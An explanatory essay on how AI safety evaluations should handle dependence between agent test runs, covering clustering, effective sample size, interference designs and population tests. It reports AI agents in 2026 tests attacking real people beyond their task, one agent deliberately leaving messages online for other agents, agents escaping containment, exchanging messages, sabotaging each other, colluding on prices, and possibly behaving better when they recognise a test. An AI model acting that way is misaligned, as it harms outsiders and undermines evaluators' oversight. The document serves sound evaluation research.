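An evaluator can make test runs independent by isolating them from each other, but only if the isolation works. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, ran many agents on the same cybersecurity challenge. One agent left messages for other agents on the public internet, and later agents found and used the messages.

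### Ten runs out of 122

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 test runs, using seven models and two simulated computer networks. AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure the most the models could do. In ten runs, an agent took actions beyond the scope of its task that targeted real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions and found no evidence that they caused real-world harm.

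The 19 actions were "not separate incidents", in AISI's words, because most came from one agent's sustained activity. Dividing 19 by 122 would therefore mostly measure how long that agent kept going.

Counting runs instead of actions gives a rate of 10/122, or 8.2%. If the runs were i.i.d., the 95% Wilson interval would be 4.5% to 14.4%. But the formula uses only those two counts, so the interval would be the same whether ten agents went out of scope for unrelated reasons or one did and persuaded nine others to follow.

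### Seven models in one average

Nine of the ten runs involved Claude Mythos 5, as its developer confirms in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The tenth involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Splitting the runs by model gives very different rates:

| Model | Runs | Out of scope | Rate | 95% interval if runs are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
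| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The pooled rate depends on how many runs AISI gave to each model. It would have been 1.3% without Mythos 5 and 20.9% with Mythos 5 alone.

Pooling does not make the interval too narrow for this mix of models. If the runs were independent, each with its own model's rate, the standard error would be about 2.3 percentage points, slightly below the 2.5 points from the pooled formula. But few people want to know how often this exact mix goes out of scope. Someone predicting an eighth model's behaviour has only seven observations, one per model, with rates ranging from zero to 21%.

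The difference between models is unlikely to be luck. If the ten out-of-scope runs had been spread at random among the 122, Mythos 5 would have had at least nine of them only about once in 3,000 tries. However, this calculation also assumes that the runs were independent, and contact among the Mythos 5 runs could have produced some of the clustering.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports a later AISI experiment that avoids this problem. A language model simulated the outside world, so the agents had no real internet on which to leave anything for each other. The experiment tested eight models on 100 invented cybersecurity scenarios, with 200 to 500 runs per model. Mythos 5 attempted the last step of an out-of-scope attack in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models did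 so in at most 1% of runs.

Mythos 5 had five runs in each scenario, so its 500 runs may carry as little information as 100 independent ones. Even then, the standard error would be about 5 points, far less than the 53-point gap between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so runs of different models are clearly not identically distributed.

It is less certain how well these rates predict behaviour outside the simulation. Claude Opus 5 both simulated the outside world and classified the results, so any quirk of that model could affect every run. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. Anthropic's newer models went out of scope far less often than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models were better behaved or only better at recognising the test.

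Runs of a single model can differ too. In some of the July runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to conclude wrongly that it had to go out of scope to solve the challenge. AISI thinks this contributed to agents going out of scope but does not fully explain it, because some did so even when they had the instructions they needed. The 20.9% for Mythos 5 therefore combines runs where the task was solvable with runs where it looked impossible within scope.

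An agent's existing context also affects what it does. Järviniemi and colleagues restarted Mythos 5 from a summary of its most serious July run, just before one of the out-of-scope actions, and simulated what followed. They added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the target was a real person unrelated to the test. With all 16 included, Mythos 5 still went ahead in all 25 replays, although when asked separately it usually answered that doing so would harm a real person. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, Mythos 5 went ahead in 3 of 25 replays.

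The text an agent inherits can lower its rate of a behaviour from 100% to 12%, and a test that only asks questions can miss the behaviour entirely. The inherited summaries described the agent's own earlier work, so the replays do not measure how it would react to another agent's message, but they make it plausible that such a message could have a large effect.

### What contact does to the interval

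The agent that left the messages offered to collaborate with others on the same challenge and explained how to reuse what it had left behind. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that this was a Mythos 5 agent in a different run from the most serious case, and that it left the material deliberately.

Contact of this kind can change a later run's chance of going out of scope and correlate its outcome with those of earlier runs. In an invented example, 43 agents run one after another, and each has a 5% chance of going out of scope if it finds nothing from earlier runs. The first agent to go out of scope leaves a public message, which every later agent reads, raising its chance to 20%.

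On average, 5.9 of the 43 agents (14%) go out of scope, which is between the 5% rate for an agent on its own and the 20% rate for an agent that has read a message. If the evaluator repeated the test many times, the number of out-of-scope runs would have a standard deviation of 3.6, compared with 2.3 for independent runs with the same average. In 11% of repetitions, no agent would go out of scope, because no agent would leave the first message. With independent runs, this would happen in 0.2% of repetitions.

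Widening the interval accounts for the correlation between runs but not for the changed rate. If the average correlation between pairs of runs were 0.05, AISI's 122 runs would carry about as much information as 17 independent ones, and the interval would range from about 2% to 30%. That interval would still be for the combined rate of agents that had read messages and agents that had not.

The total of ten also isn't enough to estimate the correlation. All 122 agents had access to the same internet, so the test may amount to one observation of a connected population. A single group isn't enough to measure how much groups vary, which was also the problem with the programming tasks from a single software project.

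To account for connections between runs, evaluators have to group runs by what they could have read, whatever their outcome. If all nine Mythos 5 failures were connected and only they were grouped, there would be one failing group and 34 clean runs, and the failure rate would drop from 20.9% to 2.9%. But some of the clean runs may also have come across the messages and ignored them, so they would belong in the same group. Runs that finished before the first message appeared could not have been affected by it, so they can still help to estimate the rate for agents on their own.

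We also cannot tell from the counts whether the messages caused any of the ten out-of-scope runs, because an agent that used them might have gone out of scope anyway. In October, Järviniemi and colleagues were sharing the transcripts with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, so it could review them independently.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) had already examined a larger case at OpenAI from the same month. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, so their individual scores would not have measured what they could do alone.

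Test runs gained access to the outside world for different reasons. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that AISI allowed internet access on purpose, Anthropic and Meta connected some earlier tests to the internet by accident, and OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment. The reason matters for deciding who was at fault, but any of these routes could undermine independence by letting one run affect another, though an open route does not prove that agents used it to reach each other.

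### When one run changes the next

The July incidents involved agents that made contact with each other, but a run can affect the next one without any intention to do so. Casheekar and Tangirala define two conditions that an evaluator should check before counting a score as the final result of a separate trial:

- **Outcome finality:** nothing that happens after scoring can change the result that the score claims to report.
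- **Cross-unit separation:** no run can change another run's relevant starting conditions or outcome.

Either condition can hold without the other. Suppose an agent orders a bank transfer just before its run ends. Waiting for the transfer to clear makes the outcome final, but the next run may start with a different balance if it uses the same account. Giving each run its own account prevents this, but the evaluator may still score the first run before the transfer clears.

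Cross-unit separation is also weaker than statistical independence. It rules out one run affecting another, but two separated runs can still fail together because they use the same model weights or involve the same difficult type of task.

Casheekar and Tangirala demonstrated both conditions in an experiment without a language model. Their program replayed a fixed list of an agent's actions, so any difference in the results had to come from how the evaluator handled the runs. In each pair, run A asked a small local service to change a stored value, which it did after a delay of 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds. Run B then set the value it needed. It passed if that value was still there at scoring and failed if A's change had replaced it. They ran 50 pairs at each delay.

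| How the runs used the service | Pairs in which A changed B's result |
|---|---|
| Both used the same stored value | 150 of 200 |
| Same value, but B ran first | 0 of 200 |
| Same value, but A requested no change | 0 of 200 |
| Each had its own stored value | 0 of 200 |
| The evaluator waited for A's change to finish, then reset and checked the value | 0 of 200 |

The 150 affected pairs were exactly the pairs with a delay. In those pairs, A's change arrived after B had set its value. In the others, A's change was complete before B began, so B overwrote it. Resetting an environment therefore protects the next run only if nothing from the previous run is still pending.

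Timing also determined whether A itself appeared to succeed. The program recorded 50 successes in 200 runs when it scored each run as soon as the run stopped, and 200 successes when it waited for the service to finish, although the actions were identical.

The 150 in 200 does not estimate how often real test runs affect each other, because the delay alone decided the outcome. The 50 repetitions at each delay always agreed, and the result would have been 150 in 150 without the zero delay. Casheekar and Tangirala state that their counts do not represent any wider set of tests. The experiment shows that this kind of carry-over can happen and that separate storage or a checked reset can stop it, at least for one simple service and a known delay.

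### What published tests disclose

Casheekar and Tangirala reviewed the public documents for ten agent tests to find out whether readers can check for these problems. Eight state explicitly how they reset the environment or which parts they deliberately keep, and the other two do so partially. Six of the ten do not mention what happens to operations still unfinished when a run ends. RE-Bench, for example, lets agents start long computations, but its documents do not cover those still running when time is up.

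Only three of the ten evaluations give explicit evidence for scoring runs separately: SWE-bench, τ-bench and AgentCanary. The other seven describe a reset without fully stating what it covers or how to check that it worked. OSWorld returns each virtual machine to a saved state, but its documents do not cover services outside the machine. Cybench, a cybersecurity test, clears its containers (the closed-off environments in which agents run commands) but provides less evidence about anything outside them. Neither reset would remove a message on a public website, which is outside both the virtual machines and the containers.

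Casheekar and Tangirala picked the ten tests in the review to cover different ways in which effects can outlast a run, so the three-in-ten result does not estimate the rate among agent tests in general. One person did all the coding, without a second coder to check it. The coding used only public sources available on 15 August 2026, so a test with incomplete documentation may still have good safeguards in practice.

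### Leftovers, deliberate traces and memory

Accidental carry-over is the easiest kind to control because no model is looking for a way to affect the next run. A forgotten file or a late change to a database can still raise or lower that run's score. If the evaluator lists the resources that runs share, waits for pending operations to finish and verifies the reset, little may carry over. Repeating runs in a different order can reveal some of what the list missed, as it did when run B went first in the replay.

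Traces that an agent leaves deliberately are harder to control because the agent can look for places the evaluator did not think to reset. It can also write a message for another copy of the same model working on the same task, which is likely to understand it and have a use for it. By October, AISI had tightened internet access and introduced live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

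How strongly runs depend on each other can then vary with the model. A test environment may keep runs separate for a model that never leaves messages but not for one that does, so evaluators cannot assume that an environment that worked for last year's models will still produce separate runs. They also should not discard the affected runs as spoiled data, because leaving messages for other agents is itself behaviour that a safety test should detect. AISI listed it among the four most significant behaviours in the incident.

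In some tasks, one session is supposed to affect the next. If a personal assistant is meant to remember earlier conversations, removing its memory would change what the test measures. Casheekar and Tangirala recommend treating each connected series of sessions as one unit of analysis. AgentCanary similarly keeps information between sessions when a task is meant to span several, and isolates those tasks from each other.

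Larger units mean fewer observations. Suppose an evaluator tests 20 separate assistants for 50 sessions each and sees no failures. Treating the 1,000 sessions as independent would give a 95% upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate per session. If each assistant counts as one unit, the evaluator can conclude only, at the same confidence level, that fewer than about 14% of such assistants would fail at some point in their first 50 sessions. Clearing the memory after every session could justify the 0.3% bound, but only for assistants whose memory is also cleared after every session in deployment.

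## How can a safety evaluation account for dependence between agents?

The evaluator who tested 20 assistants for 50 sessions each could count 1,000 observations or 20, depending on how people would use the assistants. Evaluators therefore have to decide what a test should establish before counting its observations.

### Start with the claim

Casheekar and Tangirala recommend that evaluators first write down which outcome the score represents, over what period, and what counts as one unit. They can then work out which files, messages and unfinished operations matter. Claims that sound similar can need very different units:

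| Claim | One unit | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that starts fresh and works alone rarely deletes files without permission | A run | Isolated runs |
| An assistant with lasting memory rarely leaks data in its first 50 sessions | An assistant | Full series of 50 sessions |
| A team of five agents rarely delivers unsafe code | A team's project | Whole teams |
| A population of 1,000 agents rarely has a mass failure | A population | Whole populations, kept apart from each other |

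The evaluator also has to define a mass failure in advance, for example as more than 100 of the 1,000 agents leaking data within the same hour. Someone who picks the threshold after seeing the results can make almost any population pass.

Units are often nested within larger units. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) divides agent tests into scenarios, instances of each scenario and repeated samples of each instance. It combines these levels using coarse-graining, a method from physics in which a fluid is described as a continuous whole instead of as separate particles. Evaluators can average pass rates from one level to the next, but the uncertainty needs more care, particularly when there are few instances.

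### Isolate the runs or group them

Under Casheekar and Tangirala's rule, an evaluator can count runs separately only if they have blocked every relevant route between the runs or shown that it cannot affect the results. Otherwise, the evaluator should model the connection or treat the connected runs as one unit.

Evaluators who block a route also need to check that the block worked. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, proposes that an independent verifier do this. For example, if a network control is meant to keep agents off the public internet, the verifier examines a separately collected record of network traffic to see whether the control stopped a test connection. Neither the agents nor the control can alter this record. The verifier checks again whenever a change to the environment could affect the control. Lu also points out that stopping an agent may not stop the work it has delegated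 or scheduled, so a shutdown has to cover that work too.

Evaluators can be wrong about which runs were isolated. In 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and disclosed three incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, it found that the search had missed another set of runs with internet access. These included a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

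Casheekar and Tangirala propose an "open-effects record" to make such gaps easier to find. Whenever an agent starts an operation or creates something that may outlast its run, the evaluator notes what it is, which system is responsible for it, its status when the run ends and how it could reach another run. An empty record doesn't prove that nothing carried over, because some effects may have gone unrecorded.

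When isolating runs is impossible or would spoil the test, an evaluation can group connected runs and count each group as one unit. In Casheekar and Tangirala's replay of paired runs, grouping turned 400 rows of results into 200 units. It did not remove the effect of run A on run B, so grouping can give a valid error bar for the connected runs but does not show how either would have gone alone.

### What 1,000 grouped runs are worth

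Suppose 1,000 runs end without a failure, but they took place in 50 groups of 20, and the runs in each group shared a server. The groups are independent of each other, and the correlation within each group is 0.1. By the earlier formula for the effective sample size, the runs are worth

1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.1) ≈ 345 independent runs.

The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 3/345, or roughly 0.9%, instead of 0.3%.

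This figure is approximate because the formula describes the variance of an average, while the bound depends on the chance of seeing no failures at all. That chance depends on how failures cluster, and several patterns have the same correlation:

| Pattern of failures, each with a correlation of 0.1 | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| Occasionally all 20 runs in a group fail; otherwise runs fail independently | 0.3% |
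| Some groups are hard, and each run in them has about an 11% chance of failing | 0.7% |
| When a group has any failures, it has about three | 0.9% |

So 0.9% is close to the worst case for this correlation. Whole groups fail together in the pattern with the lowest bound, so a low bound on the average failure rate does not show that the risk of a mass failure is low.

The evaluator also cannot learn the correlation from these data, which is a more serious difficulty. If every run has the same result, the evaluator cannot tell whether runs in the same group resemble each other more than runs in different groups. Miller's clustered standard error is then zero. *evalci* estimates uncertainty by resampling whole groups, but every resample would contain only successes. A result with no failures is compatible with a correlation of 0, which gives a bound of 0.3%, and with a correlation of 1, which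 leaves 50 observations and a bound of 5.8%.

The value of 0.1 must therefore come from other evidence, such as earlier tests in which some runs failed. The evaluator could also measure the correlation between milder problems in the same runs, though serious failures may cluster differently. Without good evidence, the cautious choice is to count 50 observations.

Spreading the same number of runs over more groups helps. With 200 groups of five and the same correlation, the 1,000 runs would be worth about 714 independent ones. Miller suggests reporting the number of groups next to the number of questions, which would let readers tell these designs apart.

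### Experiments in which units affect each other

Safety evaluators often want to measure the effects of contact between agents, whereas grouping treats contact as a complication. Statisticians call it interference when the treatment of one unit changes another unit's outcome. *Network experiment designs for inferring causal effects under interference* notes that random assignment is straightforward for i.i.d. units and much harder for units that interact.

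Vaccine trials have long had this problem, because vaccinating one person can protect others. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* describes a two-stage design that randomises whole groups, then the people within each group. In 2008 Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran worked out how to separate a treatment's effects on those who receive it from its effects on those around them. They assumed "partial interference", meaning that people can affect others in their own group but nobody outside it.

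An evaluator could use the same design to measure how a malicious instruction spreads. Take 40 separate teams of ten agents. In half the teams, chosen at random, one randomly selected agent receives the instruction, and in the other half, five do. Suppose these percentages of agents then leak data:

| | Teams where one agent receives it | Teams where five agents receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that received it | 20% | 32% |
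| Agents that did not | 3% | 12% |
| All agents | 4.7% | 22% |

The direct effect of receiving the instruction is 17 percentage points in the teams on the left and 20 points in those on the right. The indirect effect is 9 points, because agents that did not receive the instruction leaked data 12% of the time when five teammates had received it and 3% when only one had. A test of isolated agents could measure the effect of receiving the instruction but not the indirect effect.

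The estimate of the indirect effect is less precise if teammates tend to behave alike. If the 280 agents that did not receive the instruction were all independent, the 9-point difference would have a standard error of about 3.5 points. With a correlation of 0.3 within teams, it would be about 5.4 points, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The design also fails if messages travel between teams, so the evaluator has to verify that the teams are isolated from each other.

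Many systems don't divide neatly into separate teams. Aronow and Samii (2013), in *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference*, developed a method for networks. The evaluator defines an exposure mapping,

Dᵢ = f(z, θᵢ),

where z lists which agents received the treatment, θᵢ describes agent i's position in the network, and Dᵢ is the resulting exposure. A simple mapping might have four categories, according to whether an agent received the instruction itself and whether at least one of its neighbours did.

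Agents with many neighbours are more likely to be exposed, meaning that at least one neighbour received the instruction. If each agent receives it independently with probability 10%, an agent with one neighbour has a 10% chance of exposure, while an agent with five has a 41% chance. A simple average over exposed agents would therefore overrepresent well-connected ones. Aronow and Samii correct this by weighting each result by one over the agent's probability of exposure, which gives a weight of 10 to the agent with one neighbour and about 2.4 to the agent with five. The evaluator can calculate these probabilities from the random assignment and the network. An agent with no neighbours can never be exposed, so the evaluator has to exclude it from the comparison.

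The method depends on choosing a mapping that captures everything relevant about how other agents are treated. Aronow and Samii explain that if every agent had a unique exposure under every assignment, nobody could estimate an average effect, because no two results would be comparable. This is a difficulty for language models, since two agents almost never have identical contexts. An evaluator therefore has to treat some differences as irrelevant, for example by assuming that it matters whether an agent's neighbour received the instruction but not how the neighbour worded its next message.

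Recent methods still need such assumptions. *Design-based Estimation and Inference on Quantile Exposure Effect under General Interference* (2026) studies effects on different parts of the outcome range, which could help safety evaluators who care most about the worst cases. It assumes that a unit's exposure depends only on its neighbourhood in the network. If agents forward instructions intact, that neighbourhood could soon include the whole population.

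Random assignment matters because agents that come across a message by themselves may differ from those that don't. Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation observes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) that the OpenAI agents that exchanged messages in July were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Comparing agents that found it with agents that didn't would therefore mix the influence of the messages with this earlier difference. Inside a contained test, an evaluator can avoid the problem by randomly choosing which agents see a message.

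### Testing whole populations

If the claim is about a population, the evaluator has to run several separate populations. Suppose an evaluator runs 20 simulations, each with 1,000 agents, and none ends in a mass failure. This gives 20 observations for the claim about mass failures, so the 95% upper bound on the probability of one per simulation is about 14%, the same figure as for the 20 assistants.

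Treating the 20,000 agents as independent observations would give 0.015%, nearly a thousand times lower. That figure would not apply to mass failures, because only a group of agents can have or avoid one.

The same simulations can provide much more evidence about individual agents. If none of the 20,000 agents fails and the correlation within each population is 0.01, they provide as much information as about 1,800 independent agents, so the upper bound on the failure rate per agent is about 0.16%. This bound applies to agents inside such a population, and agents working alone may fail at a different rate.

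Large populations are sometimes very predictable, as in the naming game, so a few simulations may be enough to show what typically happens, but not to rule out a rare alternative. Lowering the bound on mass failures from 14% to 1% would take 299 simulations without a mass failure. The simulations may not be independent either if they all depend on one flawed component, such as the model that simulates the users.

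A useful population test also has to vary the conditions that could change the result. Earlier experiments suggest at least these:

| What to vary | Example of a comparison | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | The same agents in groups of 1, 5, 50 and 500 | Behaviour that appears or reverses only in larger groups |
| Order | Several randomly chosen speaking orders | Outcomes that depend on who goes first |
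| Model mix | Copies of one model, then several models together | Influence that a test with copies would miss |
| Shared information | One false report for everyone, then a different one for each agent | Failures that line up because agents have the same source |
| Channels | No contact, then private messages, then shared files | Which kind of contact matters |

An evaluation that includes groups of one can distinguish the two ways independence-based estimates fail. If an agent's average failure rate differs between groups of one and larger groups, contact has changed its marginal distribution. If failures also cluster within some groups more than chance explains, the agents are dependent. Using the same tasks in every condition makes these comparisons more precise. Miller recommends this for comparing two models, and it works equally well for one model in two settings. If the scores have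 equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing them by task halves the variance of the difference.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) contains several tests of this kind. In one, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent each favoured the right one. A single agent given all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents did so about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models only 17% to 36% of the time. With 400 groups per model, these differences are too large to be due to chance. Part of the gap between single agents and groups comes from splitting up the information rather than from interaction, but deployed teams often have to work with split information too.

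Another experiment shows why evaluators should vary the channels between agents. Three to eight agents set prices for the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Removing direct messages did not make the agents independent, because they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

An evaluation that compares interacting agents with separate ones also has to give both groups the same task. In Anthropic's search for software flaws, 45 cooperating agents found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. But the cooperating agents used about four times as many tokens and could search anywhere, and about half of the flaws they found were outside the areas assigned to the separate agents. Within those areas, both groups found about the same number of flaws per token.

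Anthropic gave three copies of a model conflicting instructions about which programming language to use for the same software. Some copies sabotaged the others, and some agreed to a truce. The company reports results by episode, with 120 episodes per model. The episode is the right unit for a claim about how such conflicts end, because counting 360 agents would triple the apparent sample without adding any conflicts.

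### Predicting a population from single agents

Running hundreds of large populations can take too much compute. Flint and colleagues' naming game suggests that evaluators could instead measure how one agent responds to each possible memory, and then calculate what a population of such agents would do.

The same idea could work for a safety test. Suppose an evaluator shows an agent messages from other agents, varies the share of them that have broken a rule, and gets these invented results:

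| Share of others breaking the rule | Chance that the agent breaks it |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 10% | 4% |
| 20% | 15% |
| 30% | 35% |
| 50% | 70% |
| 100% | 90% |

In a large population where every agent sees the current share of rule-breakers, the share settles at a level where agents break the rule at that same rate. Joining the test results with straight lines gives two stable levels, at about 1.4% and 83%, and a tipping point at 25%. A population that starts with no rule-breaking settles near 1.4%. If a faulty update or a group of attackers temporarily pushes the share above 25%, it climbs to 83% and stays there. Six sets of single-agent tests are enough to find this risk, but the usual test, in which the agent sees no other agents, would show only the 1% rate of rule-breaking.

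The calculation is sensitive to errors near the tipping point. If the true response between 20% and 30% were three points higher than measured, the tipping point would fall from 25% to 22%. The calculation also assumes that agents respond only to the share and that the population is large. The evaluator therefore needs to run some live populations of several sizes and compare the results with the prediction.

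Measuring every possible memory soon becomes impossible. With ten words instead of two, the naming game would have about 10 billion memory states instead of 1,365. The method is therefore most promising where a few broad categories of context may be enough, such as for narrow behaviours with an obvious social cue. One example is whether an agent copies a violation it has seen others commit.

### Cost, realism and unknown partners

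Population tests require many runs mainly because conditions multiply. Four group sizes, four speaking orders, three model mixes and two kinds of shared information make 96 combinations. Running each 20 times takes 1,920 populations, and even if a combination produces no failures, the upper bound on its failure rate is still 14%. Evaluators can reduce the number of runs by testing a random selection of combinations first, then devoting most of the runs to the planned deployment and the combinations that look most dangerous.

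Testing many combinations also produces false alarms. If contact had no effect, 96 comparisons at the usual 5% significance level would still produce about five apparent effects. *evalci* can correct for this across all the pairs of models it compares, and evaluators could apply the same correction to group sizes or speaking orders.

A simulation may also leave out whatever causes trouble in practice. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing in stages, starting with simulations and gradually allowing more potential for real harm. It also recommends combining this evidence with observations of actual use and deliberate attempts to make the system fail, because no single method is reliable enough. Staged release is slower, but it can expose an unrealistic assumption while few people depend on the system.

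How much of the population an evaluator can test depends on who controls it. In their 2026 report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations follow agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. A company that controls every agent can test them together before deployment. On the open internet, it doesn't know which agents its own will meet, and future partners may run on models that don't exist yet. Tests with hostile partners can reveal some weaknesses, but estimating an average failure rate requires assuming how often the agent meets each kind of partner. It is safer to limit the safety claim, and if possible the agent's permissions, to the kinds of partners that the evaluator has tested.

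Models that recognise a test may behave differently in deployment, so *Evasive Intelligence* (Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues, 2026) recommends varying the test environment and reporting the worst result. In a population test, recognition would also be a common cause of the agents' behaviour, because one unrealistic detail could make every agent in all 20 simulations behave well.

### Why single-agent tests are still worth running

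Tests of isolated agents are still useful. Many deployed agents work alone, and for them such a test may be the right one. It is also the cheapest way to catch serious problems early. If one agent can already write working malware, the developer does not need to simulate 1,000 agents to learn that the model is dangerous.

Single-agent results are also the baseline for measuring the effect of contact. Without them, an evaluator who sees 6% of agents fail in a population cannot tell whether or how contact changed the failure rate. When something goes wrong, one agent's transcript is much easier to understand than the records of a thousand agents.

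Anderson accepts that single-agent tests might in theory bring out the same worrying behaviour, but argues that they cannot show how a larger group would develop or what it could do. This is a good reason to add population tests for models that will work in groups, but not to start with them, since tests of one agent with carefully chosen messages in its context can show which populations are worth paying to test.

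Barnett and Thiergart similarly think developers should probably run evaluations even when they cannot justify the underlying assumptions, because the results are still informative. But they think developers should not use those results to argue that a system is safe. By the same reasoning, a single-agent test that finds no problems can support a claim about isolated agents, but developers need further evidence to make a claim about agents that interact.

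### What changed in 2026

After the July incidents, evaluators worked mainly on isolation. AISI began to require a specific justification for giving agents internet access, check that agents can solve each task by the intended route, and audit past evaluations for similar behaviour. According to Lu, three US agencies jointly issued guidance on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation, and the Australian Signals Directorate published advice on securing test environments. NIST worked on statistics, publishing guidance on statistical models in February and a separate draft on practices for automated benchmark tests. It announced the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until the end of March.

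Developers did less to test populations of agents. Anderson reviewed the system cards that companies publish with new models and, as of 26 August 2026, found only two multi-agent evaluations: some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5, and Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses. Anthropic's experiments on groups of agents, published that month, went much further. However, they studied how agents behave together and did not estimate failure rates for a particular deployment. Anderson considers Anthropic's August risk report broadly reasonable about present risks, but thinks it underestimates the chance of widespread correlated failures.

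Better reporting would take far less work than running more population tests. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a checklist for describing the context and limits of an evaluation, and Barnett and Thiergart want outside experts to review the assumptions that developers publish. Either format could include a few lines on independence: what counted as one unit, how many there were, which routes between them stayed open, how the evaluator checked that the others were closed, and what correlation the evaluator assumed. For the grouped runs above, the entry might read: "No failures in 1,000 runs, in 50 groups that each shared a server. Assuming a correlation of 0.1 within groups and none between them, the 95% upper bound is about 0.9%. We did not test agents in contact with other agents."
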